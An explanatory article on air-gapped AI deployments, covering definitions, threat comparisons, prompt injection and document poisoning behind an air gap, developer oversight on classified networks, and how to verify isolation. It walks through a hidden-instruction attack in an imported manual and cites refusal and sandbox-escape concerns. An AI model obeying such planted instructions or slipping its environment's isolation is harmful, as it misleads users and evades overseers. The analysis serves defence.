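# Air-gapped AI deployments: what network isolation removes and which risks remain

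## What an air gap is and what an isolated AI system contains

An air-gapped AI deployment is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs on computers with no connection to any outside network. Data gets in or out only when a person carries it, for example on a USB drive. Organisations that hold secret or legally protected information use these systems to run a model without sending that information to a provider over the internet. Isolation prevents attackers on the internet from reaching the system directly, but an employee can still carry in a harmful file by mistake or cause harm deliberately. The system's safety therefore depends largely on the data people carry in and out and the employees who have access to it.

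Most official definitions of an air gap go back to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007; RFC 4949). The glossary defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and whose logical connection, if any, is not automated, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other.

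The glossary sets no internet standard, but CNSS (2015), the committee that sets security rules for US national-security systems, copied the entry word for word into its own glossary. That glossary applies to every federal department and contractor handling classified information. The entry is also in NIST's *Glossary*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compiles from its own publications and the CNSS glossary. NIST tells readers not to treat its entries as official or preferred definitions.

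Under Shirey's definition, an air gap is a relation between two systems rather than a property of one machine. A server with no cable to the internet may still have one to an office network, and if the office network reaches the internet, so does the server. Anyone who claims an air gap should therefore name what is on each side. The network behind the gap is the isolated side, and the networks outside it are the connected side. People who work with classified information call them the high side and the low side.

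The rule about manual transfer requires a person to carry the data but not to look at it. An employee can therefore carry an infected disk to the isolated system without breaking the rule.

The definition also does not mention radio. In October 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on security rules, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to the group's mailing list, asked for a stricter rule, under which nobody could undo the separation without a physical act that leaves evidence, such as a cable where no cable should be. Josefowitz worried that people would otherwise think they could achieve "no wireless" in software. The definition in CA/Browser Forum's *NCSSR 2.0.5* (2025) is stricter than Shirey's and reads "Physically and logically separated, disconnected,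 and isolated from all other Systems". For an AI server, Josefowitz's test is more practical than the 2025 definition, because if an administrator can disable a Wi-Fi card in the settings, malware or another administrator can enable it again.

### Diodes, logical isolation and air-gapped clouds

Several arrangements resemble an air gap, and vendors sometimes sell them under that name. A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, which is also the core of the definition in NIST's *Data Diode*. Ordinary network software cannot work over such a link unaided, because a sending computer normally waits for a reply and none can come back. Suppliers therefore add software on both ends. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* describes this combination of hardware that physically cannot return anything to the source network and software that replicates databases and imitates the servers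 each side expects.

A diode meets neither of Shirey's conditions, since the link is permanent and data crosses it without a person's involvement. Its protection depends on which way it points. If it points inward, no secret can leave through it, but a poisoned file can enter without anyone handling it. If it points outward, the isolated side can send its logs to a monitoring team, but malware there can send documents out by the same path.

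Logical isolation separates networks by software or configuration, such as firewall rules or virtual machines, on equipment that is still physically connected. It also includes guards, which NIST defines as computers that act as gateways between two systems with different security policies and mediate the transfers between them. This separation can be strong, but a single wrong rule or exploitable flaw in the firewall reconnects the two sides without any visible change to the equipment.

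The industry uses the term "air gap" loosely. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?*, a security vendor's guide, includes "operational air gaps", which rely on firewalls and keep some connectivity, and "electronic air gaps", which are diodes. *What is an air gap?*, written by Flinders and Smalley for IBM, starts from physical isolation, and TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* rules out wireless links as well as cables. Buyers therefore have to ask what connections a system sold as "air-gapped" still has.

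In an "air-gapped cloud", a provider runs data centres for a government, separate from the public internet, and government staff reach them over their own network. The gap, if it meets the definition, lies between that whole network and the internet. The model's users, who may number in the thousands and work in many buildings, are on the same side of the gap as the model, and so is anyone else who gets onto the network.

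In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) order these degrees of separation into five "connectivity regimes", numbered C0 to C4. They present the scheme as their own proposal, not an established standard.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband link to a cloud | In the cloud, or partly on site | Continuously, from the provider |
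| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | On site, with the cloud as a fallback | By frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and synchronises from time to time | On site | In scheduled windows |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | On site | As signed files over controlled channels or media, one-way links included |
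| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to external networks | On site, with everything installed beforehand | By hand, with a check before anything goes into use |

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis put permanently installed diodes in C3 rather than C4 because they use the strict definition of an air gap, under which any transfer across it is manual. A network behind a firewall cannot count as C4 either, even if traffic rarely passes through. C0 and C1 may have the same link to the cloud and differ only in where the model runs, so the steps do not measure connection alone.

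The scheme is useful because it ties each regime to its main dangers. According to the paper, the chief worry at C0 and C1 is theft over the network. At C3 and C4, it is the supply of updates, removable media, insiders and covert channels, which send data through something not meant for communication, such as radio emission from a cable. The scheme was designed with small field devices in mind, and the paper's update method was tested on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. But the ordering of dangers depends on the machine's connection rather than its size, so it also applies to a server room.

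### The parts of the system

An isolated AI system contains more than the model, and most of its parts began as files on the connected side. An artifact is any file that staff bring in to build or run the system. The easiest way to see what each artifact does is to follow a question from a user's screen to the answer.

A user's question goes first to the serving software, which loads the model into memory, queues requests from many users and returns the answers. This software usually depends on many other packages, and staff often import them all together as a container, a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The accelerator drivers run below the serving software and let the operating system use the graphics processors or similar chips that do the arithmetic. Drivers run with high privileges, so a flaw in one can give an attacker control of the entire machine.

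If the system answers from the organisation's own documents, the software next searches the retrieval corpus, the collection of texts it may pass to the model with a question. This search usually relies on a second, smaller model, called an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. An index stores these lists. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and passes them to the model along with the question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that this separates knowledge from the model, and that replacing the documents is often the only practical way to keep a disconnected assistant current.

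A tokenizer then cuts the combined text into short pieces and gives each piece a number. Every model needs the tokenizer it was trained with. Someone who alters the small tokenizer file changes what the model receives, even though the model's own files stay the same.

The model processes the numbers using its weights, the billions of values it learned in training. Nearly all of the model's behaviour comes from the weights, but no one can determine that behaviour by inspecting them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour without replacing the model. An agency might use one to make answers follow its reporting style. The model produces new numbers one at a time, and the tokenizer turns them back into text for the user.

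The logs record who asked what and when, and often the answer too. No outside provider watches an isolated system for misuse, so an investigator may have little other evidence. The logs also collect the organisation's most sensitive questions in one place. Users can read whatever the system will retrieve for them. Administrators are the people whose accounts can change the system, its logs or other people's access. They can also replace the model's weights or delete the record of having done so.

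The corpus and the logs contain secrets from the first day. If the model only reads documents while answering, its weights keep nothing from them. But if an organisation trains the weights or an adapter on its documents, part of their content may be recoverable from the result. For this reason, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis treat both weights and retrieval corpora as sensitive for privacy. A copy of the trained weights then needs the same protection as the documents.

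### Who runs isolated AI systems

In a well-documented early case, Microsoft placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud isolated from the internet, on a network that only the US government could reach (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live in May 2024 for a potential 10,000 users, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

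The model was static, meaning it could read files but did not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said this was to stop the model from absorbing secrets in one person's questions and revealing them later. Microsoft also claimed that no major language model had run fully disconnected from the internet before. That claim depends heavily on the word "major", since anyone could already download a smaller model and run it on an offline computer.

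By 2026, models from several large providers were being used in classified environments, in one case to analyse targets in Iran, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. A classified environment can itself be a large network, so this does not show how isolated each deployment is. These models, like Microsoft's, answered questions without learning from the data. The Pentagon was discussing letting companies train versions of their models on classified material inside accredited data centres, which would put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights.

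Suppliers now sell AI products for air-gapped use. In June 2026 NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presented a combination of the company's Nemotron open models with software from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, for US agencies to run on air-gapped machines. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies can train these models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. A month later the trade publication ExecutiveBiz described a device from the contractor BigBear.ai for information up to one of the highest US classification levels. The device can run connected or fully air-gapped, using models stored on it when air-gapped. In ExecutiveBiz's *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments*, a salesman for the data company Cloudera said that intelligence teams already ran language-processing models on classified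 data behind air gaps, but he did not name a team. Because all of this information comes from sellers, it is good evidence that the products exist but weak evidence of how many agencies use them or how complete the isolation is once the equipment is installed.

### An example agency

The risks are easier to judge with numbers attached. Suppose that an agency runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The model has 70 billion parameters, or individual weights. At 16 bits, which is two bytes, for each weight, the file takes up

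70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

The agency can also use a compressed version that stores each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte. This version takes up 35 GB, or a little more in practice because the format also stores scaling factors. The compression rounds every weight to one of sixteen levels, so the compressed model may answer some questions differently, and a test of one version does not fully cover the other.

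Either version fits on a USB drive, so one person can bring in the whole model in one trip. Someone could also take it out the same way, along with anything it had learned from the agency's files.

The system serves 200 users, searches a corpus of 50,000 documents and has three administrators. Once a quarter, staff carry in new documents, software updates and sometimes a new model. They check all the media on a dedicated computer, the transfer station, before anything reaches the isolated side. No cable or radio link joins the two sides, so the agency belongs in C4. If the agency installed a diode to bring in documents every night, the system's answers would be more up to date and the agency would move to C3.

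## What isolation removes and what it costs the defender

Some of the protection that people credit to an air gap comes from running the model on one's own servers, which the example agency could do without isolating them. The table therefore compares the agency's servers on an ordinary office network that has internet access to the same servers behind an air gap.

| Threat | Own servers, connected | Own servers, air-gapped |
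|---|---|---|
| Break-in from the internet through an exposed service | Remains | Removed |
| Provider's view of prompts | Removed | Removed |
| Live theft of documents or weights | Remains | Weakened: the thief needs a carrier or a covert channel |
| Remote command of planted malware | Remains | Weakened: the malware has only the orders it arrived with |
| Theft of cloud credentials | Weakened: no cloud account for the model, but perhaps remote logins | Removed for the running system |
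| Denial of service from outside | Remains if outsiders can reach the server | Removed |
| Misuse by authorised users | Remains, and no provider watches for it | Remains, and no provider watches for it |
| Prompt injection | Remains | Weakened: the model cannot send data out |
| Poisoned model files or documents | Remains | Remains |

To break in remotely, an attacker needs a service that accepts messages from outside, such as a login page. No message crosses an air gap, so even a badly flawed service is safe from the internet, but any of the 200 users or an infected laptop on the isolated side can still attack it. If administrators leave the serving software without a password because no outsider can reach it, every machine on the isolated network can use it.

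The air gap also prevents outsiders from flooding the system with requests, but a user inside can still halt it, for instance with a script that submits thousands of long documents at once.

A cloud provider normally receives prompts in readable form because the model has to process them. The provider's staff may then see them, and so may anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. Data can also leak to other customers. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on language-model systems, mentions a flaw in open-source software used by ChatGPT that leaked users' names, email addresses and payment addresses. The agency avoids these risks by running the model itself. The air gap also blocks any usage statistics or crash reports that the serving software tries to send to its maker.

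Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, an intruder could copy the agency's 140 GB model in about 19 minutes. An air gap removes that link, so the intruder needs a covert channel or someone to carry out a drive. At an assumed 1,000 bits per second, a covert channel would take about 35 years to leak the model but only 24 seconds to leak a page of 3,000 characters. Slow channels therefore threaten passwords and short documents far more than model weights.

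Malware usually contacts its operator for instructions, and the operator adjusts the attack after seeing what the malware has found. An air gap breaks that exchange, so the attacker has to write every instruction in advance, often without knowing how the machine is configured. Malware that arrives on a drive can still delete or alter files at a set time, and a later drive may bring it new instructions.

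Cloud customers identify themselves with passwords and API keys, which are strings a program sends to show that it may use a service. A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere. The isolated system has no such keys, and its passwords work only on machines inside. However, the staff who download updates still have accounts on the connected side, and someone who steals one of those accounts could replace the update files before anyone carries them across.

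Isolation does not stop an authorised user from looking up a neighbour in the files or asking the model to help with something illegal, because that user is already inside the isolated network.

Moia and colleagues sort threats by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity (whether data and answers are correct and unaltered) or availability. An air gap mainly protects confidentiality, and it also protects availability against outsiders. It does little for integrity, because altered weights and false documents come in by the approved route.

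### Prompt injection behind an air gap

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document the model will read. The serving software gives the model the user's question and the retrieved passages as one continuous text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

In August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity tried this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that stores incoming email in a searchable database. Their email contained text designed to turn up when a user searched for banking information, along with instructions that changed Copilot's behaviour. They aimed to hijack a payment, so a false answer was enough and no data had to leave the company. The case is included in a presentation published by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics.

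The same attack could reach the agency on a drive. Suppose a supplier's manual in the quarterly import contains a paragraph in white letters on a white page. The paragraph includes a claim that a certain pump passed its safety inspection, and instructions for any AI assistant to leave out reports to the contrary and send the user's documents to a web address.

1. Staff scan the manual at the transfer station. The scanner looks for malicious code and finds none, because the paragraph is ordinary text.
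2. Staff add the manual to the retrieval corpus.
3. Months later an engineer asks about the pump, and the software retrieves the paragraph for the model.
4. The model follows the hidden instructions. It reports that the pump is safe and tries to send the documents out.

On a connected system with a web tool, the model could put the stolen text into the web address it requests, and the attacker's server would record it. The request fails behind the air gap, but the engineer still reads that the pump is safe.

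The damage can go further if the model has tools, which are programs it can call to act for the user. A model that can write to the maintenance database could change the inspection record itself, and the next person to check would find the false entry in an official file. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that an injection could delete records or bias decisions, "like having a spy in your ranks". Caspi co-founded a company that finds such flaws, so he stands to gain from the warning, but both his examples would work without an internet connection.

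Data can also leave in text the model writes. An attacker might use a hidden instruction to make the model add a project's code number to every summary it drafts for release. A reviewer could mistake it for a part number and approve the summary, and an employee would then carry the summary out of the isolated network. This method is slow and works only if the attacker can read the finished document. The risk is greater for an agency that publishes its reports or sends them back to suppliers.

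Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how far false documents can mislead an offline model. They took 30 questions that their isolated system had answered correctly, then gave it a new set of documents containing planted false passages. The system accepted the set because it carried a valid signature. Afterwards it answered none of the 30 questions correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Of those 14 answers, 13 also passed the system's automatic checks, which compared answers with the retrieved passages and so could not detect errors in the passages themselves.

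The test was small and used planted facts rather than hidden instructions. Some crude attempts would probably fail against a larger model. But no model's training data shows whether a particular pump passed inspection last spring, so any model has to answer questions like this from the documents.

Isolation makes prompt injections harder for an attacker to refine. If a model is online, the attacker can try an injection, see the result and improve it. Someone who plants a paragraph in a manual for an isolated model to read may never learn whether it worked. Open weights reduce this protection, because the attacker can download the same model and test injections on it.

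The agency can limit the damage by giving the model read-only access to its files and having a person approve every change it proposes. Showing users the passage behind each answer helps them notice when the model misreads a source, but not when the source itself is forged. For decisions such as whether a pump is safe, the engineer should therefore check a second record that did not come from the supplier.

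### The Lincoln Laboratory's case for isolation

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) presents air-gapped AI as the secure alternative to cloud models for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. The report comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, and was sponsored by a US Air Force AI programme. It argues that cloud models bring risks of training-data exposure, prompt injection and hidden biases that could influence reports or executives' decisions. It also argues that cloud providers can see every query their customers send, and that data-protection laws make it risky to outsource intelligence work to foreign companies.

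The objection that providers can see users' prompts is correct, but running the model on a local server is enough to prevent this. IDA, a US defence research institute, says that its OnPrem.LLM software runs models with "no risk of data leakage" both behind corporate firewalls and in air-gapped networks. Neither arrangement sends prompts to a provider. But "no risk" overstates the security of the firewalled setup, because malware on a connected server can send out whatever the model reads.

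The legal argument also depends on where the data is and who handles it. Using a local server in the right country avoids sending personal data abroad. The rest of the EU's data-protection regulation applies whether or not a system is air-gapped, including its limits on how long an organisation may keep logs about named people.

Viggh and Tsagaratos cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. According to Defense Daily, Samsung engineers gave ChatGPT source code and internal notes by mistake in 2023, and the company immediately banned generative AI. A local model would have given the engineers a safe alternative, but it would not have stopped them from putting the code into ChatGPT. An isolated network would have, provided that the code existed only there.

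Training-data exposure covers two risks. The first is that a provider will train its models on the agency's prompts, which running the model locally removes. The second is that a model trained on the agency's own secret files may repeat them to employees who should not see them, and an air gap does not prevent this.

Hidden biases are in the model's weights, so they are present wherever the agency installs it. But a local copy stays the same, so the agency can test one version thoroughly without a provider suddenly replacing it. A local server does not change the risk of prompt injection, and an air gap only prevents an attack from sending data out.

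An air gap is therefore needed mostly against attackers who can get through a firewall. An agency that expects such an attack from a foreign intelligence service has good reason to isolate its system. A hospital that mainly wants to keep patients' notes from an AI provider could get most of the benefit from a well-maintained local server and avoid much of the cost.

### Who can oversee use on a classified network

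A provider that can no longer see prompts can't notice misuse in them. Court proceedings in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed how little a developer can see or do once its model runs on a classified network. Not all of these networks are strictly air-gapped, but the developer's position is much the same.

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from military systems. In March the government told a court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations if the company thought the military was crossing its "red lines", according to an AFP report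 in The News. Anthropic replied in an April filing that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons exists only in the contract. Many of these details come from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government did not rebut them.

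The government then argued instead that the danger was a future version of Claude, which Anthropic could "poison" before delivery. The California court rejected this in August, finding no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. It noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before use.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a broader law, by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, the judges also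 relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and considered it reasonable to fear a refusal during a military operation. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. A developer has no live control over an isolated model, but the developer's training choices remain in the weights. If the agency's model refuses a legitimate task, the developer can't change a setting from outside. Staff have to test the model on the agency's real work before importing it to find such refusals.

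OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement that keeps the developer involved. The model is deployed only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety software, including classifiers (programs that check how people use the model) that it can update. OpenAI employees with security clearances also take part. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and it criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. This is OpenAI's own account of its contract, and outsiders cannot check how well the arrangement works. To copy it, the example agency would have to give the developer's staff and software continuing access to the system.

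The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google has no right to veto the government's operational decisions and agreed to adjust its safety filters on request. Over 600 employees protested in an open letter. The Next Web points out that Google cannot see queries or answers on air-gapped classified networks, so it cannot tell whether the military respects the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

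The Pentagon holds that military decisions belong to the president and the officials he appoints, and that no supplier should be able to veto a lawful operation. That is a serious argument against a remote off switch, which an enemy might also find and use. It leaves open who should look for unlawful use. On an isolated network, only employees of the organisation under scrutiny, or inspectors it lets in, can check.

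An agency that downloads an open-weight model has even less outside supervision, since the developer may not know that the agency exists. The agency therefore needs its own reviewer who does not report to the managers whose staff use the system.

### What the defender has to replace

Reviewing how people use the system takes time. Suppose each of the 200 users asks 20 questions a day and an automatic filter flags 1 percent of them. At five minutes each, the 40 flagged questions take a reviewer 3 hours and 20 minutes every working day. The reviewer needs clearance for everything in the corpus. None of the three administrators should do the job, because the reviewer also has to check what administrators ask.

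The agency also loses outside threat detection. Security companies monitor many customers, so an attack on one can produce a warning for the others within hours. The isolated system's monitoring covers only its own events, and its scanners detect only the threats listed in the last import. Security patches also arrive only with the next delivery.

When something goes wrong, an outside engineer cannot log in to help. The agency has to bring in someone with a clearance or carry the logs out. Since the logs contain secret questions and answers, an employee must remove the sensitive parts before the logs leave, and may also remove the clue the engineer needs.

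Isolated networks also run older models. In the cloud, switching to a new model means changing a setting. An engineer writing on tianpan.co (2026) explains that behind an air gap the same change requires a signed package, a new security review and a record of everyone who handled the files. If imports are quarterly, the review of a model released the day after a delivery can't begin for three months. The agency also has fewer models to choose from, because developers offer many of the strongest only as a service and supply them to isolated networks only under special contracts.

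Galpin-Swan (2026) warns in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* that buying processors and installing an open model is only the start. An isolated organisation must also build and run the monitoring, identity checks, audit records and many other services that come with cloud platforms. Galpin-Swan works for DXC Technology, which sells this kind of engineering, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty. The agency can still check his list against its own plans. Any listed service it now gets from a cloud provider will need software and a trained employee on the isolated side.

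The agency also needs spare hardware. Shakudo, a company that sells AI platforms, notes that an isolated system has no cloud service to fall back on, so if the server fails, the assistant stops. Two graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each can hold the agency's 140 GB model, with 20 GB left for questions in progress. A full spare set means buying four processors, two of which may sit idle for most of the year. The agency could use the spare pair to test new models before release, but if the main server failed during a test, staff would have to stop testing to restore service.

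## Checking that the network is isolated

An air gap protects a system only if nothing connects it to outside networks, and staff can be wrong about that for years. A network diagram shows the intended design, but a contractor may have added a modem since it was drawn, or a technician may have left a borrowed cable in place.

The best-known evidence is old and comes from industrial plants. Seán McGurk was director of the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre in July 2011, when he testified at a House of Representatives hearing on critical infrastructure (*Cybersecurity*, 2011). After leaving the department, he told FedScoop that he had assessed more than 500 infrastructure systems around the world. Each time, he was told that the system was not connected to the internet, and he never found this to be true. On average, he found about 11 direct connections between the control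 systems, which run the machinery, and the owner's office network.

These figures come only from McGurk's recollection, and he was working for a network-security company when he gave them. Plants also had business reasons to connect, since managers want production figures on their office computers. AI systems described as air-gapped in 2026 therefore won't necessarily have 11 hidden links each. But operators' claims of isolation were poor evidence in those plants, and the example agency should not rely on its own claim either.

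### Connections that staff overlook

A computer with two network cards can join two networks that look separate on the diagram. Suppose an administrator's computer has one cable to the isolated network and another to the office network for email. Even if the computer does not pass traffic between the cards, malware that arrives by email can read files from the isolated network and send them out through the office network. This mistake is easy to make with AI servers because many have several network ports: some for users, some for fast links to other servers and one for management.

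The management port belongs to the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board. Administrators use the controller to restart the server or see its screen remotely, and it keeps running while the server is off. Organisations often connect all their controllers to one management network, including those of isolated servers. An attacker who gets into that network may be able to restart an isolated server with software they choose. Some controllers can also use the server's ordinary network port, and some switch to it automatically when their own port has no cable. Unplugging the management cable may then move the controller to the main network instead of disconnecting it.

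Shared equipment can connect the two sides even when their computers have no direct link. If one storage or backup system holds files for both, someone who controls it from the connected side can copy the retrieval corpus or replace the weights without contacting the AI server. A printer may have Wi-Fi, a fax line or a second cable to the office. Many desks also have a switch that lets one person operate two computers in turn from the same keyboard and screen. Some of these switches work over a network, so anyone on that network may be able to see the isolated machine's screen and type on its keyboard. Others have USB sockets, and pressing a button can move a drive left in one from the connected computer to the isolated one, bypassing the transfer station.

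Wireless links are harder to see. Many laptops and desktop computers come with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and either can connect to a phone in seconds. A maintenance technician may plug in a laptop that was on the internet that morning. Suppliers of cooling units and backup batteries sometimes fit cellular modems to diagnose faults remotely.

In July 2026, attackers used controllers' cellular modems, which had default passwords, to hit more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota, according to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report of a conference speech by the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan. The case does not show how often operators forget that a modem is there.

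### Connections that AI software tries to make

Developers of AI software usually assume that it will have internet access. At start-up, a program may contact a public repository to look for a newer version of the model, even when a copy is already on the disk. It may download the tokenizer separately the first time someone needs it. Commercial software may contact a licence server once a month and stop working if it gets no reply. Many programs send telemetry (data about usage and faults) to their makers. Installation scripts download packages from public collections, and one package may require dozens more.

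Behind an air gap, all these requests fail. A failed telemetry request may go unnoticed, but a missing tokenizer stops the assistant. Suppose the agency's server restarts and the serving software will not load because it lacks one small file. The next delivery is two months away, and 200 people are waiting. An administrator could use a phone to connect the server to the internet, download the file and disconnect within 15 minutes.

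During those 15 minutes, any program on the server can use the link, including dormant malware that needs instructions from outside. If the agency's 50,000 documents average 100 kilobytes of text, they total 5 GB, which a phone uploading at 50 megabits per second could send in about 13 minutes. The server may also save the phone's hotspot and rejoin it the next time the administrator brings the phone into the room.

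The agency can prevent most of these emergencies by rehearsing each delivery on the connected side. Staff install the whole system on a spare computer, disconnect it from every network, delete any files it downloaded automatically and start it again. If it fails because a file is missing, they add that file to the delivery. They should then set the clock forward several months and restart the system, because a licence that works today may expire before the next delivery.

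A rehearsal can miss features that nobody tries, such as one that downloads a file only when a user submits a scanned page. Staff therefore also need a way to recover without an outside connection. The simplest is to keep the last working version on a disk on the isolated side.

### The check step by step

The check starts from a written statement of what is on each side of the air gap. At least one person who did not build the network should take part, because people tend to overlook their own shortcuts.

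1. List every network interface on every machine. The operating system can produce a list, but it may leave out the management controller's port and any card without a driver, so staff also have to examine the hardware. If each of the 200 users has a computer with one wired port, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, there are 600 interfaces on the desks alone, and 400 of them are radios. The list can still miss equipment that nobody thinks of as a computer, such as battery units and door controllers.

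2. Trace every cable by hand from one end to the other, including storage cables, phone lines and the cables of keyboard-and-screen switches. If a cable ends at a network switch, staff have to find out what else uses that switch. Tracing can miss cables behind walls unless staff use a tone tester, which puts a signal on one end so that a colleague can find the other. It cannot find wireless links.

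3. Remove the radios. If a radio is part of the main board, staff can disable it in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware, and protect that setting with a password. This is weaker than removal, not least because a firmware update may restore the factory settings. A sweep with a radio receiver can find devices that staff overlooked, but only if they transmit during the sweep. Even hardware without a radio gives off some signals, which call for shielding and distance.

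4. Capture traffic passively. A recording computer receives a copy of everything that passes through a switch and sends nothing itself. Staff then look for unknown devices and for requests to outside addresses. A device that makes one brief call every 30 days has only about a 1-in-30 chance of appearing in a single day's recording, so the capture should run for more than a month. It misses anything that does not pass through that switch, such as data a modem sends over the phone network. The recording computer has to stay on the isolated side afterwards, because it may hold users' questions.

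5. Attempt outbound connections from each machine, through each of its interfaces. Staff set up a test server on the internet and try to reach it by name and by numeric address, using several kinds of traffic. They try from an ordinary office computer first, because if that fails too, the test itself is broken. They also read the test server's log, since a message can get out even when no reply comes back. This step can miss a link that works only at night or needs a setting the tester does not know.

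6. Repeat the check after every change, including repairs, firmware updates and contractors' visits, and compare the results with the previous list. The repeat may miss a phone hotspot that someone used for 15 minutes between two checks. The server's own log may show it, provided that the administrator who made the link has not deleted the entry.

The agency needs all six steps because a single step can miss a link, such as a management controller on a shared network. The operating system's list may omit the controller, the recording from the main switch does not contain its traffic, and the outbound test runs through other ports, so staff find the link only by following the cable.

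The outbound test can prove only that a network is connected. Even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it is isolated, because there may be a link that a firewall happened to be blocking that day.

### Physical separation and logical isolation

A network behind a good firewall can pass the outbound test as easily as one with no cable to the outside. But a colleague may notice a new cable or radio, whereas a changed firewall rule isn't physically visible. An inspector of a logically isolated network therefore has to read the configuration of every device that separates the two sides, and the result holds only until the next change. Vaughan made the same distinction in the speech that Computertrends reported, saying that a setting that turns off the internet on a shared cloud computer is a rule, not an air gap.

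Logical isolation is still useful behind an air gap. If the agency's servers block all traffic to outside addresses by default, an administrator who connects one to a phone hotspot still can't reach the internet from it without also changing that rule. The rule would also block malware, unless the malware had gained enough control of the server to change it.

### Offline training at AI companies

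In 2026, several AI developers' supposedly isolated test and training environments turned out to have a route to outside systems. In October, OpenAI said that it now trains its most capable models without internet access. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes an open letter that goes further by asking organisations to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet by default. The letter's 499 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

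OpenAI paused frontier training in September and restarted it on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Its models still practise with browsers and other tools, but they browse stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says training and most evaluation do not need the live internet. It has not said what safeguard improvements would lead it to restore access. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, relaying a TechCrunch report, notes that it is unclear how well this training will work compared with training on the open internet.

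Cutting off a model's internet access is weaker than air-gapping the data centre. OpenAI says it can always prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary model access to the real internet", but a company with a good firewall could make the same claim. OpenAI also uses virtual machines to separate models from the computers they run on. Its own tests found flaws in several of these virtual machines, and it says it has fixed them.

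Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October, according to UNN, that full separation would in effect require a company to station its research teams at the data centres, wherever those are. He called this "a huge overhead" and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X that training runs need many outside resources and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments.

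OpenAI's experience supports Adler's view of how large the cost is. In August OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays", even though it had not air-gapped its data centres. But weak isolation can also disrupt training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had stopped parts of its training after the July incident and was still holding back its largest planned runs.

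Adler's objection applies most strongly to a company that isolates its data centres when its competitors do not. The open letter also calls for common international standards, which could spread the cost across the industry. Such standards would not make the work cheaper or settle Adler's doubt about how much security it adds.

The example agency would avoid most of this overhead. Its three administrators can work in the same building as the server. It runs a finished model that changes at most once a quarter, so no distant research team needs to log in.

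## Moving data across on removable media

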